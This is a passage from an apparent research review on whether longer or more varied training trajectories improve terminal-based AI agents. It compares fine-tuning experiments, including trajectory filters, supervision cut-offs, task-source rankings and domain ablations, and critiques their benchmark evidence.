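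To test whether agents struggle with long tasks because they lack long-horizon supervision, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on short tasks and the other on long ones. They would use the same teacher, harness, kinds of software and number of training tokens for both, then test each model on short and long tasks with ample time. If missing long-horizon supervision is the problem, the model trained on long tasks should outperform the other mainly on long tasks. An equal advantage on short and long tasks would suggest that its training data were simply better.

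## Whether training on longer trajectories makes better agents

Researchers have run several partial versions of that experiment with supervised fine-tuning. The most careful keep the base model and the teacher fixed and vary only which trajectories the student sees, or how much of each. These are the best available test of the fourth premise, that long trajectories supply the decisions that short ones leave out.

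### Dropping the shortest trajectories

Raoof and colleagues use a standard procedure to compare more than 100 ways of preparing training data. For each, they collect 10,000 trajectories, usually from a compressed version of the model GLM-4.7 working through Terminus-2. They then train Qwen3-8B on these trajectories for seven passes, using at most 32,768 tokens per example. Each training run takes 160 GPU-hours.

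They test each trained model three times on every task in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenThoughts-TBLite, which has 100 terminal tasks of graded difficulty and serves as a quick stand-in for Terminal-Bench 2.0. To rank the options, they convert each score into standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, then average the three results. This keeps SWE-bench, where the scores vary most, from dominating the ranking.

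One of their comparisons concerns which trajectories to discard.

| Filter | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only trajectories with at least five turns | 29.0% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
| Discard trajectories that hit the time limit | 26.7% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Discard trajectories from subagents | 23.0% | 17.3% | 10.9% |

The five-turn filter did best on all three benchmarks. But 10,000 longer trajectories also contain more training text than 10,000 shorter ones. To remove this advantage, Raoof and colleagues built two datasets of about 145 million tokens each, one containing only trajectories of at least five turns and the other a random sample.

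| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five turns | 9,859 | 24.7% | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| Random sample | 14,470 | 19.3% | 17.1% | 7.1% |

Training on the filtered data led to about five more solved tasks out of 100 on SWE-bench Verified and three or four more out of 89 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both gaps are a little more than twice their standard error. The gap on OpenThoughts-TBLite is within the noise.

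These standard errors measure variation between repeated tests of the same trained model, but training a second model on similar data can also change the score. Two models trained with the five-turn filter, on almost the same number of trajectories, scored 29.0% on SWE-bench Verified in the first comparison and 24.7% in the second. That 4.3-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of the filter. The result is still the most direct evidence that very short trajectories are a poor use of a training budget, but it comes from only one pair of training runs.

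Five turns is also a low threshold. The filtered trajectories average about 14,700 tokens and the random ones about 10,000. If the filtered ones are typical of the longer trajectories in the pool, nearly a third of the pool, if not more, must have had fewer than five turns. The random sample therefore probably contained thousands of attempts in which the teacher ran a few commands and stopped. The experiment shows that including these attempts makes the trained agent worse, but it doesn't compare ten-turn trajectories with forty-turn ones.

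The filter also changes the mix of tasks, because a task that takes at least five turns is usually harder than one that takes two. In the earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, the tasks stayed the same, and the longest successful attempts were no better as training data than the shortest. Both results make sense if students benefit from tasks that need more turns, but not from longer attempts at the same task.

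Another comparison by Raoof and colleagues partly supports this. Choosing the tasks for which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses raised the average score over the three benchmarks from 14.1% to 17.4%. But choosing the tasks with the shortest responses also raised it, to 16.0%, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gain.

Raoof and colleagues kept the five-turn filter for their final dataset of 100,000 trajectories. After training on it, Qwen3-32B solved 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 7.5%, and 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 29.1%.

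### Cutting the same trajectories at different points

Dang and colleagues varied the supervision horizon, which is how much of each trajectory the student trains on, counted from the start. They trained Qwen3-8B in four runs on the same 59,407 completed trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, cutting them off at 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens.

They then had each model attempt every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times.

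| Cut-off | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10.2 hours | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8K | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12K | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16K | 50.8 hours | 110 | 26 | 9 |

A summary table in the paper lists 24, 25, 29 and 26 as accuracy percentages, but these are the numbers of tasks each model solved at least once. Each model made eight attempts at each of 80 tasks, and the share of successful attempts rose from about 12% at 4K to 17% at 12K.

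Raising the cut-off from 4K to 12K increased the number of successes by 42%. Raising it from 12K to 16K added no successes and took 43% more training time. The same four models followed this pattern on two other benchmarks. From the shortest cut-off to the longest, they had 44, 55, 65 and 64 successes on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 96, 118, 139 and 137 on OpenThoughts-TBLite. The plateau is therefore not limited to one benchmark, but it could still be an accident of the training runs, because every benchmark tested the same models.

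A later cut-off adds more training text as well as later turns, and Dang and colleagues didn't include a run with equal amounts of text. Some of the gain up to 12K may therefore come simply from training on more text. Raoof and colleagues' result at equal token counts suggests that the extra text isn't the whole explanation.

The plateau is also weak evidence about very long trajectories, because the highest cut-off, 16K tokens, is short for a terminal agent. It would remove more than half the text of a typical trajectory in the longer of the two *Terminal-Universe* training sets, and probably even more from TerminalHorizon's 40-turn trajectories.

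### From stopping too early to continuing too long

Dang and colleagues concluded from the four models' behavior that the cut-off affects how long an agent persists. In their account, the 4K model stops too early, the 12K model continues for about as long as is useful, and the 16K model often continues for too long.

On a task called simple-web-scraper, the 4K model never recovered after seeing the bug. In some attempts it treated the faulty output as acceptable. In others it edited the final report instead of the underlying corrupted data file, or spent the rest of its budget on an unrelated error.

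The cut-off could explain early stopping. The teacher declares a task complete in the last turn, so cutting a long trajectory removes its ending, and the only endings left in the 4K data come within the first 4,096 tokens. A model trained on this data might learn to end tasks early, regardless of what the terminal shows. If so, the later turns help both because they contain repairs and because they contain realistic endings.

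The best evidence for recovery comes from individual tasks. The table shows how many of the eight attempts succeeded.

| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modernize-fortran-build | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| crack-7z-hash | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| simple-web-scraper | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| vim-terminal-task | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In modernize-fortran-build, the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so every success includes a recovery. The 16K model solved it seven times and averaged 12.9 turns, compared with 15.5 for the 8K model, so it seems to have made better repairs rather than just more attempts. Only the 12K and 16K models solved crack-7z-hash, and their attempts averaged 27 and 33 turns, respectively.

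The last two tasks show that persistence can hurt performance. In many failed attempts at simple-web-scraper, the 16K model had already written a working script. It then tried to fix a small formatting problem, and either kept making corrections or broke the script. Across all tasks, successful attempts averaged 10.8 turns at 12K and 12.7 at 16K.

The evidence for this excess persistence is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. From the 12K model to the 16K model, 11 tasks improved, 13 got worse and 10 stayed the same. The average change was about one success per task, which is roughly what chance would produce with eight attempts. The 4K model also doesn't always stop early. Its attempts at vim-terminal-task averaged 28.3 turns, more than those of any other model.

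It is also unclear whether better recovery explains the overall gain. Dang and colleagues used a program to sort the successful attempts by whether the terminal had shown an error. Between 4K and 16K, successes with an error rose from 61 to 83 and successes without one rose from 17 to 27, so the share with an error fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. But when they sorted the attempts at 36 tasks by hand, the share with a recovery rose from 39% to 44%. Training on later turns seems to have made the agent better in general, with especially large gains on a few tasks that require recovery.

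### Why longer supervision might stop helping

Dang and colleagues explain the plateau as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A student trained on only the beginning of each trajectory doesn't learn what to do later, but one also trained on the later turns has to learn about many more situations from the same number of trajectories.

They express this as a bound on how well the student imitates the teacher. Suppose a task has up to $T$ decisions, and the student trains on the first $H$ decisions of $N$ trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

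$$\Delta_H \le B(H) + E(H), \qquad E(H) = \Gamma M\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\left(\log\tfrac{2}{\delta} + \mathcal{C}(H)\right)}$$

$\Delta_H$ is the trained student's average loss in imitating the teacher over the whole task, minus the lowest average loss it could have reached with better training. $B(H)$ and $E(H)$ are the two kinds of error.

Many policies can match the teacher equally well on the first $H$ decisions and then behave differently. The **error from cutting**, $B(H)$, is the extra loss over the whole task if the student turns out to be the worst of these policies. It is zero when $H = T$, and Dang and colleagues assume that it never rises as $H$ grows.

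**Error from limited data.** $\mathcal{C}(H)$ is the logarithm of the number of policies that differ from one another somewhere in the first $H$ decisions. It can't fall as $H$ grows, because a longer prefix contains every situation in a shorter one and usually adds new ones. $M$ is the largest possible loss on a single decision. $\Gamma$ measures how much a small error on the first $H$ decisions can grow over the whole task.

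The proof has three steps:

1. For any one policy, the average loss on $N$ independent trajectories is probably close to the true average. To make this hold for all distinguishable policies at once, the margin of error has to include $\mathcal{C}(H)$.
2. Training picks the policy with the lowest measured loss. Its true loss on the first $H$ decisions is therefore at most two margins above the lowest possible one.
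3. Multiplying this gap by $\Gamma$ extends it to the whole task, and adding $B(H)$ covers the decisions that the training data left open.

As $H$ grows, the first error falls and the second can rise, so the bound may be lowest at an intermediate $H$. Quadrupling the number of trajectories $N$ would halve the second error and leave $B(H)$ unchanged. If the theory is right, 12K tokens is not the best cut-off in general, and developers with more data should benefit from later cut-offs.

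However, a bound that is lowest in the middle doesn't prove that the actual error is lowest there. As Dang and colleagues acknowledge, the bound concerns imitation in situations that the teacher reached. It therefore leaves out situations that the student's own mistakes create, and it doesn't predict how long an agent will persist. $\Gamma$ could also be so large that the bound is useless in practice.

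The second error, which comes from limited data, doesn't have to keep growing either. $\mathcal{C}(H)$ can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies the student can represent, the same quantity that appears in Foster and colleagues' result. If $\mathcal{C}(H)$ gets close to that limit early in a trajectory, later turns add little to this error.

Dang and colleagues checked both parts of their explanation on trajectories longer than 16K tokens. The 12K model fitted the first 16K tokens of these trajectories better than the 8K model did, as expected if $B(H)$ falls. Both models also gave the teacher's text a lower probability later in a trajectory, even in parts their training had covered. This suggests that later behaviour is harder to learn, although neither measurement directly estimates the terms in the bound.

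### Training in two stages

If the later turns are harder to learn, it may help to introduce them gradually and to leave out the hardest ones. Dang and colleagues call their version of this selective refinement:

1. Train the model on all trajectories, cut at 8K.
2. Use this model to calculate the average log-probability of the teacher's text after the 8K mark in each longer trajectory.
3. Keep the trajectories with the highest averages, which are the ones that best fit what the model has already learned.
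4. Train the model further on these, with the cut-off at 12K or 16K.

Training on the 75% most probable trajectories with a 16K cut-off raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved at least six times out of eight from 9 to 14. Keeping only the most probable half gave 122 successes and reduced total training time from 50.8 to 39.1 hours.

Dang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right long trajectories matters more than training on all of them, but their control experiments support this only weakly at 16K.

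| Training at 16K | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| One stage, all trajectories | 110 |
| Two stages, all longer trajectories in the second | 123 |
| Two stages, random 75% | 122 |
| Two stages, most probable 75% | 126 |
| Two stages, least probable 75% | 114 |

Thirteen of the sixteen extra successes appeared without any selection, and the other three are within the variation between test runs. Selection had a clearer effect with a 12K cut-off and only a quarter of the trajectories. The most probable quarter gave 125 successes, a random quarter 116 and the least probable quarter 108. But using all the trajectories gave 120, so the gain from selection was still modest.

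Two-stage training also increases the amount of training. The model makes two passes over the data in each stage, so it sees the start of each longer trajectory four times instead of twice. A single-stage run with four passes would show whether the order matters or only the amount. Successes still plateau with two stages. When the second stage included all the longer trajectories, successes rose from 97 at 8K to 120 at 12K, and then only to 123 at 16K.

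Selecting probable trajectories may also make an agent more reliable on a narrower range of tasks. At 16K, the model trained on the least probable 75% of trajectories solved 30 different tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 26 for the model trained on the most probable 75%. However, it solved most of the additional tasks only once or twice. If long trajectories are valuable because they contain unusual situations, filtering for familiar behaviour could remove some of that value.

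### Very long and unfinished trajectories

Dang and colleagues took their trajectories from a larger collection, which Pi, Lam and colleagues built to train the Nemotron-Terminal models and describe in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Training on this collection raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.5% to 13.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 3.4% to 27.4%.

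Pi and colleagues normally cut trajectories at 32,768 tokens. Most trajectories are shorter than that, but some are much longer, so they tested whether Qwen3-8B would benefit from a limit of 65,536. In some runs they also used YaRN2, which extends the amount of text a model can handle.

| Limit in training | Limit in testing | YaRN2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 40,960 | No | 13.0% |
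| 32,768 | 65,536 | In testing only | 11.9% |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | No | 10.3% |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | In training and testing | 11.9% |

All four scores are within the margin of error, about two points either way. The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because both models were tested with the same limit and extension method. Their scores are identical, so the extra text in training made no measurable difference.

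Pi and colleagues suggest that the longest trajectories are noisier and less informative than the rest. That may be true, but this experiment can't show it, because most trajectories already fitted within the lower limit and doubling that limit changed only a small part of the training data. A better test would train one model on only the long trajectories and another on an equal amount of text from shorter ones.

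Their experiment on unfinished trajectories had a much larger effect. In this experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B only on their synthetic terminal tasks.

| Trajectories kept | Number | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Only completed attempts | 104,603 | 6.7% |
| Only attempts that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |

Pi and colleagues offer two explanations. The filters removed more than half the data, and failed attempts may show the model realistic errors and ways to recover from them.

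The amount of data probably isn't the main reason, since 139,841 unfiltered trajectories from one of the collection's two kinds of synthetic task were enough to reach 12.4%. The other kind reached only 6.2%, so if the filters removed more of the first kind, the change in the mix could explain much of the loss. On a separate set of adapted mathematics, programming and bug-fixing problems, removing unfinished attempts made no significant difference (8.1%, compared with 9.7% for the unfiltered data).

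Unfinished attempts are probably longer than average, since a teacher that doesn't finish often works until it reaches a limit. Keeping only completed or successful attempts may therefore remove many of the longest trajectories and hardest tasks. The *TermiGen* experiment described earlier is consistent with this, because its student did best when all failed attempts stayed in the data.

This also complicates Dang and colleagues' result. They used only completed trajectories so that unfinished ones wouldn't confound the comparison. The gains might level off at a different length if unfinished trajectories were included.

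### Training on tasks that grow longer

Cutting trajectories changes how much of a task the student sees, but not the task itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, made longer tasks by repeatedly extending the reference solutions of existing ones. They had Qwen3.5 models attempt the new tasks, then trained two models from the same family on the successful attempts.

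The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B. Terminal-Bench Hard is a set of 100 tasks from the TMax collection. The last column gives the average partial credit on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench instead of the share of tasks solved.

| Training data | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks from one round | 42.3% | 23.0% | 21.3% |
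| Tasks from two rounds | 44.6% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Tasks from three rounds | 47.9% | 28.3% | 22.4% |

On the same three benchmarks, a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, improved from 43.8% to 49.4%, from 20.0% to 30.0%, and from 18.9% to 23.6%. The trajectories came from Qwen3.5 models, so imitation of a much stronger teacher can't explain these gains.

Each round adds new trajectories as well as longer tasks, so either could explain the improvement. If length were the main cause, the gains should be largest on long tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose, relative to its starting value, by 24% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard and 16% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The larger model's scores rose by 25%, 50% and 13%, respectively. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks measure different things, but it doesn't show the largest gains on the longest tasks.

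The timing of the gains is also inconclusive. The smaller model made three-quarters of its progress on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench after the first round, when the tasks were shortest, while the larger one made most of its progress after the third. Keeping only successful attempts also limits how much the longest tasks can contribute, because the models solve fewer of them.

Li and colleagues also compared their trajectories with five public datasets. They gave each training run the same 36.4 million tokens of supervision, counting only the text that the model learns to produce. This is fairer than matching the number of trajectories, because the datasets differ greatly in trajectory length.

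The comparison includes the OpenThoughts trajectories, which come from single commands and small bugs, and the LiteCoder trajectories, which Peng and colleagues offered as an improvement on them. The other three datasets are TMax, SETA and part of the Nemotron collection. Equal supervision removes one source of unfairness, but the datasets still differ in their teachers and topics, so even a large gap between two of them couldn't be attributed to trajectory length alone.

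A fixed token budget can also favour large datasets over small ones. The SETA training data has 1,112 successful trajectories. To fill the budget without repetition, each would need about 32,700 tokens of agent text, roughly ten times the average in Li and colleagues' own data. Training on SETA therefore probably repeats the same trajectories many times, while a larger dataset can keep supplying new ones.

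### The large gain from TerminalHorizon

Zou and colleagues report the largest improvement from deliberately long trajectories. Training on 2,852 trajectories from TerminalHorizon raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. This 14.2-point gain is about twice what Li and colleagues achieved from nearly the same starting score. A dataset of long trajectories can therefore be very effective, even for a fairly capable model.

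However, TerminalHorizon added other things besides length, so comparing the same model before and after training can't show which property of the data was responsible.

The teacher may explain much of the gain. Raoof and colleagues had five teachers attempt tasks from the same mix and trained students on the attempts. Students trained on GLM-4.7's attempts scored 8.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while those trained on GPT-5.3-Codex's scored 3.8%, even though GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on the benchmarks. The way a teacher works through tasks can therefore matter more than its own score. In TerminalHorizon, the student learns from both the teacher's way of working and the length of the tasks.

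The topics of the tasks could have a similar effect. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores ranged from 0.4% to 10.9% when only the source of the tasks changed. If the software and problems in TerminalHorizon are more like the benchmark's than those in other datasets, a student could improve without learning anything specific to long tasks.

TerminalHorizon's small number of trajectories is less remarkable given how long they are. If they average about 53 turns, as in Zou and colleagues' comparison of datasets, the 2,852 trajectories contain about 150,000 turns. Peng and colleagues' 11,255 trajectories contain about 308,000, so TerminalHorizon would have half as many turns with a quarter as many trajectories. To measure how much the later turns contribute, researchers could cut the TerminalHorizon trajectories after 10, 20 and 40 turns and replace the removed turns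 with the opening turns of other TerminalHorizon trajectories, which would keep the amount of training equal.

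## How the range of training tasks shapes what an agent does

Longer tasks usually involve more variety. An agent that works on a server for forty turns runs more programs and meets more faults than one that stops after four. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to long trajectories may therefore come from the wider range of situations. Experiments that change the source or mix of training tasks help separate the effects of length and variety. They also test the third premise, that a model fine-tuned on short tasks doesn't learn the decisions that long tasks need.

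### Four kinds of coverage

A dataset can be wide in one respect and narrow in another:

- Domains are the subject areas of the tasks, such as networking, security or data science.
- Commands are the programs and options that the teacher runs.
- System states are the conditions in which the teacher finds the machine, such as a full disk or a service that doesn't come back after a restart.
- Behaviours are ways of working that don't depend on the subject, such as reading a file before changing it or trying another approach after an error.

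The LiteCoder dataset covers a wide range of domains and commands. Its tasks come from ten domains of similar size, from build tools (12.0% of trajectories) to scientific computing (7.3%). To count commands, Peng and colleagues took the first command in each entry the teacher typed and kept those listed in tldr-pages, an index of command-line programs. They found more than 720, including rare tools such as `kubeadm`, which sets up clusters of servers. NL2Bash, by comparison, covers 102 utilities. A command counts even if the teacher ran it only once, so the total doesn't measure how much practice a student gets with each.

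System states vary much less. Every LiteCoder task starts on Ubuntu 24.04 with the same base software. The prompt for the model that builds the environments forbids extra packages and otherwise calls only for input files, so few tasks are likely to begin with a broken service or a half-finished installation. For behaviours, Peng and colleagues rely on the filters described earlier, which remove attempts that loop or give up.

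Most comparisons of datasets use the number of domains and commands, which are easy to count. But the decisions that short datasets leave out, such as checking a web page again after a restart, mostly involve system states and behaviours, and there is no standard way to count those.

### A ranking of 95 task sources

Raoof and colleagues ran the largest experiment on task sources, comparing 95 of them. For each source they collected 10,000 trajectories and trained Qwen3-8B by their standard procedure. The choice of source changed the results more than any other step they tested. The table shows eight of the sources. SuperUser, Tezos and Unix are question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network.

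| Rank | Source | Kind of task | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SWE-smith | Synthetic bugs | 32.3% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| 2 | SuperUser | Questions about computers | 13.3% | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| 3 | Tezos | Questions about a cryptocurrency | 16.3% | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| 6 | R2E-Gym | Bugs from real code changes | 28.3% | 16.6% | 4.1% |
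| 10 | Unix | Questions about Unix and Linux | 16.0% | 18.9% | 6.0% |
| 36 | NL2Bash | Single commands | 2.0% | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| 71 | InferredBugs | Small bugs in Java and C# | 14.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| 95 | AgentTuning-OS | Operating-system tasks | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.4% |

No source was best at everything. SWE-smith came first overall because of its large lead on SWE-bench Verified, but SuperUser did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Student models seem to improve most at the kind of work they were trained on.

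The subject of the tasks predicts scores poorly beyond that broad division. Questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency, produced a higher score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than questions about Unix and Linux, which look closer to the benchmark. The Tezos site also supplied only 997 different tasks, so each one needed about ten attempts to fill the dataset. AgentTuning-OS, which covers operating systems, came last.

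Chance also affects the ranking. The standard errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are mostly a little over one percentage point, and the highest of 95 noisy scores is probably higher than that source's true score. The gap between SuperUser and AgentTuning-OS is far too large to be noise, but the order of neighbouring sources is unreliable.

### How far single commands carry over

The NL2Bash result bears most directly on the third premise. Training on its single commands raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 1.5% to 7.1% in the same harness, which is 60% of the gain from the best source. The 7.1% score ties for twelfth place among the 95 sources and matches SWE-smith's 6.4% within error. NL2Bash also did at least as well as R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym, which both scored 4.1%, although bug-fixing trajectories tend to be much longer.

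On OpenThoughts-TBLite the order is reversed, with 17.6% for SWE-smith and 12.9% for NL2Bash. The difference is about twice its standard error, so training on bug fixes may still help more with terminal work than training on single commands.

NL2Bash's score of 2.0% on SWE-bench Verified is doubtful. Raoof and colleagues report an average of 10.0% for the dataset over the three benchmarks, which would require a SWE-bench score of 10.0%. Its rank also fits the higher figure, since a score of 2.0% would have put it somewhere in the sixties. The difference matters because the untrained model scored 5.3%, so training on single commands either made the model worse at fixing bugs or nearly doubled its score, depending on which figure is correct.

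Whichever figure is right, these results are evidence against the strong version of the premise, that short tasks teach nothing that helps with more complex ones. They are weaker evidence about long tasks. A score of 7.1% is about six of 89 tasks, and the best source reached about ten. Raoof and colleagues don't report which tasks each model solved, so the successes may all be on the shorter ones. Learning to operate Terminus-2 could also explain much of the gain, as it probably did for OpenThinker-Agent-v1.

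InferredBugs did worse than NL2Bash on both terminal benchmarks and much worse than SWE-smith on all three benchmarks. InferredBugs and SWE-smith both consist of isolated bug fixes, so isolation can't explain the gap. SWE-smith's Python projects match the language of SWE-bench, and its containers are ready to run, so a teacher can test its repair. If InferredBugs' Java and C# bugs came in containers that couldn't compile them, as may have happened in the original OpenThoughts release, the students were trained on much less useful feedback.

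### Mixing sources

Raoof and colleagues then mixed the highest-ranked sources in equal parts, keeping the total at 10,000 tasks.

| Sources | Tasks from each | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30.7% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 29.0% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 29.3% | 17.0% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 28.0% | 15.9% | 8.6% |
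| 16 | 625 | 26.7% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| 32 | About 310 | 20.3% | 18.7% | 6.0% |

Training on tasks from eight sources instead of SWE-smith alone nearly doubled the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by less than three points. The number of SWE-smith tasks fell by seven-eighths, but three of the seven added sources also consist of bug fixes or similar issues, which helps explain why the SWE-bench Verified score fell so little.

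The first row repeats the SWE-smith experiment from the ranking, but the model scored 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 here and 6.4% in the ranking. The two runs used nearly the same data and still differed by about two points, so the true gain from mixing may be smaller than the table shows.

With 16 or 32 sources, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell again. The same drop appeared in a second series, in which the model trained on the sources one after another instead of shuffled together, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain it. Each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the experiment can't show whether the drop came from too much variety or too many poor tasks.

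Using more sources did not hurt scores on every benchmark. In both series, the best score on OpenThoughts-TBLite came from training on 16 or 32 sources, even though that benchmark is a stand-in for Terminal-Bench 2.0. More sources may help with easier terminal tasks but not harder ones, or the pattern may be noise.

At a larger scale, the drop appeared on all three benchmarks. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from 4, 8 or 16 sources. The model scored 45.3%, 49.0% and 40.3% respectively on SWE-bench Verified, and 21.7%, 22.9% and 20.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are within the margin of error.

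#### More tasks or more attempts

Range also depends on how many different tasks each source contains. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged a dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, scores stopped improving. They concluded that the dataset needed more varied task descriptions.

They then had a language model rewrite the 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions. With these included, the same enlargement raised the 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 7.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rewritten questions contained no new underlying problems, so different wording and requirements seem to have been enough. But the team also changed the number of attempts per task, giving more to tasks for which GPT-5 Nano wrote longer responses, and this could account for part of the gain.

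Task variety mattered less in a small dataset. At 10,000 trajectories, rewriting the tasks brought no reliable improvement. Choosing tasks whose descriptions differed most in meaning did about as well as choosing them at random, averaging 14.8% and 14.1% respectively over the three benchmarks. A student model may need more variety only once it has trained on the same tasks many times.

### Removing one domain at a time

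Peng and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model ten more times, leaving out a different domain each time, to find out which domains matter. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 1.0 and 2.0 and on Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark that gives each domain similar weight. The table shows five of the ten removals.

| Training data | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench Pro | Average |
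|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 14.7% | 4.8% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| Without games | 11.9% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Without security | 11.3% | 4.8% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Without system administration | 14.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 12.6% |
| Without build tools | 16.9% | 4.5% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Without scientific computing | 14.4% | 4.8% | 21.0% | 13.4% |

Every removal lowered the average, but by no more than 2.5 points. Peng and colleagues infer that the model relies on many kinds of task rather than one critical domain. They suggest that games and security matter most because these tasks train the model to handle unusual cases and complicated dependencies.

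The results are too uneven to support that explanation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, removing a domain raised the score in six of ten cases and lowered it in two. Removing system administration gave the highest score, even though the benchmark includes system administration tasks. Each removal also reduced the amount of training data, which alone could lower the average slightly. On Terminal-Bench Pro, all ten removals lowered the score, but they were all compared with the same full model. If that model happened to do well on this benchmark, every domain would look useful.

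A similar experiment on TerminalTraj, a dataset with eight domains, found much larger effects. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compares models trained on the same number of trajectories, about 9,000, drawn from either all eight domains or seven of them. The model trained on all eight scored 29 on Terminal-Bench 1.0. Removing one domain lowered the score to between 13 and 28, with an average of about 22. Removing the domain labelled WS, apparently web services, lowered it the most.

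Because the amount of data stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that range itself matters. Removing a domain lowered the score by three points or less in three cases, but by 12 and 16 points in two others. Some domains may contain situations that the others lack, such as a service that must keep running while the agent tests it. Trajectory length could still explain part of the difference if the domains that mattered most also have the longest trajectories.

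LiteCoder's domains may overlap more, since tasks in all ten start from the same base software and have the same format. If so, removing one domain would remove fewer distinct situations. The 4-billion-parameter model also solves so few tasks that a real drop in performance would be hard to detect.

#### From terminal work to bug fixing

Peng and colleagues also tested whether training on terminal tasks improves SWE-bench scores. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 1.2% to 5.2% and the 30-billion-parameter model from 5.8% to 13.0%. They attribute the gains to long terminal trajectories, which they believe improve the models' work on software projects more broadly.

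LiteCoder includes coding and version control among its domains, so SWE-bench is not entirely new to the model. Familiarity with the harness may also have contributed to the gains. The gains are modest compared with those from direct practice on SWE-smith, after which Qwen3-8B reached 32.3% on its sample of SWE-bench tasks. Skills appear to transfer only partly between terminal work and bug fixing, in both directions.

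### Mathematics problems as terminal tasks

Pi and colleagues built the Nemotron collection from two very different kinds of material. The first is about 226,000 existing problems in mathematics, programming and bug fixing, each turned into a terminal task by a simple template. For a mathematics problem, the template adds an instruction to write the final answer to a file. These tasks have no tests, and the agent might need the terminal only to save its answer.

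A language model wrote the second part, about 264,000 synthetic terminal tasks. For the seed-based tasks, it took an existing scientific or algorithmic problem and added input files, output requirements and tests. For the skill-based tasks, it invented a scenario that combined three to five basic skills from one domain, such as parsing a file format or managing a process. All the synthetic tasks share nine ready-made containers, one for each domain, which avoids building a container for every task but limits the range of starting states.

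DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted the tasks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores after training on different parts of the collection. Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% before this training, and the margins of error are about two points.

| Training data | Trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 162,692 | 5.4% |
| Programming | 31,960 | 6.3% |
| Bug fixing | 31,661 | 7.0% |
| All adapted problems | 226,313 | 9.7% |
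| Seed-based tasks | 124,366 | 6.2% |
| Skill-based tasks | 139,841 | 12.4% |
| All synthetic tasks | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Everything | 490,520 | 13.0% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that combining different domains works better than any single source. Training on all three sets of adapted problems gave a higher score than training on any one of them, which is consistent with this. But the lead over bug fixing alone is about the size of its margin of error, and the combined set is seven times as large as the bug-fixing set.

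The synthetic tasks, however, suggest that most of the benefit came from varied tasks designed for the terminal, and little from adding other subjects. Training on skill-based tasks alone gave 12.4%, and adding about 350,000 trajectories of other kinds raised this by only 0.6 points. Training on the adapted problems first and the synthetic tasks second gave a lower score (10.4%) than training on a single mixture (13.0%).

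Including a domain in the training data can have little effect on benchmark performance in that domain. The evidence is Qwen3-32B's scores by category before and after training on the full collection.

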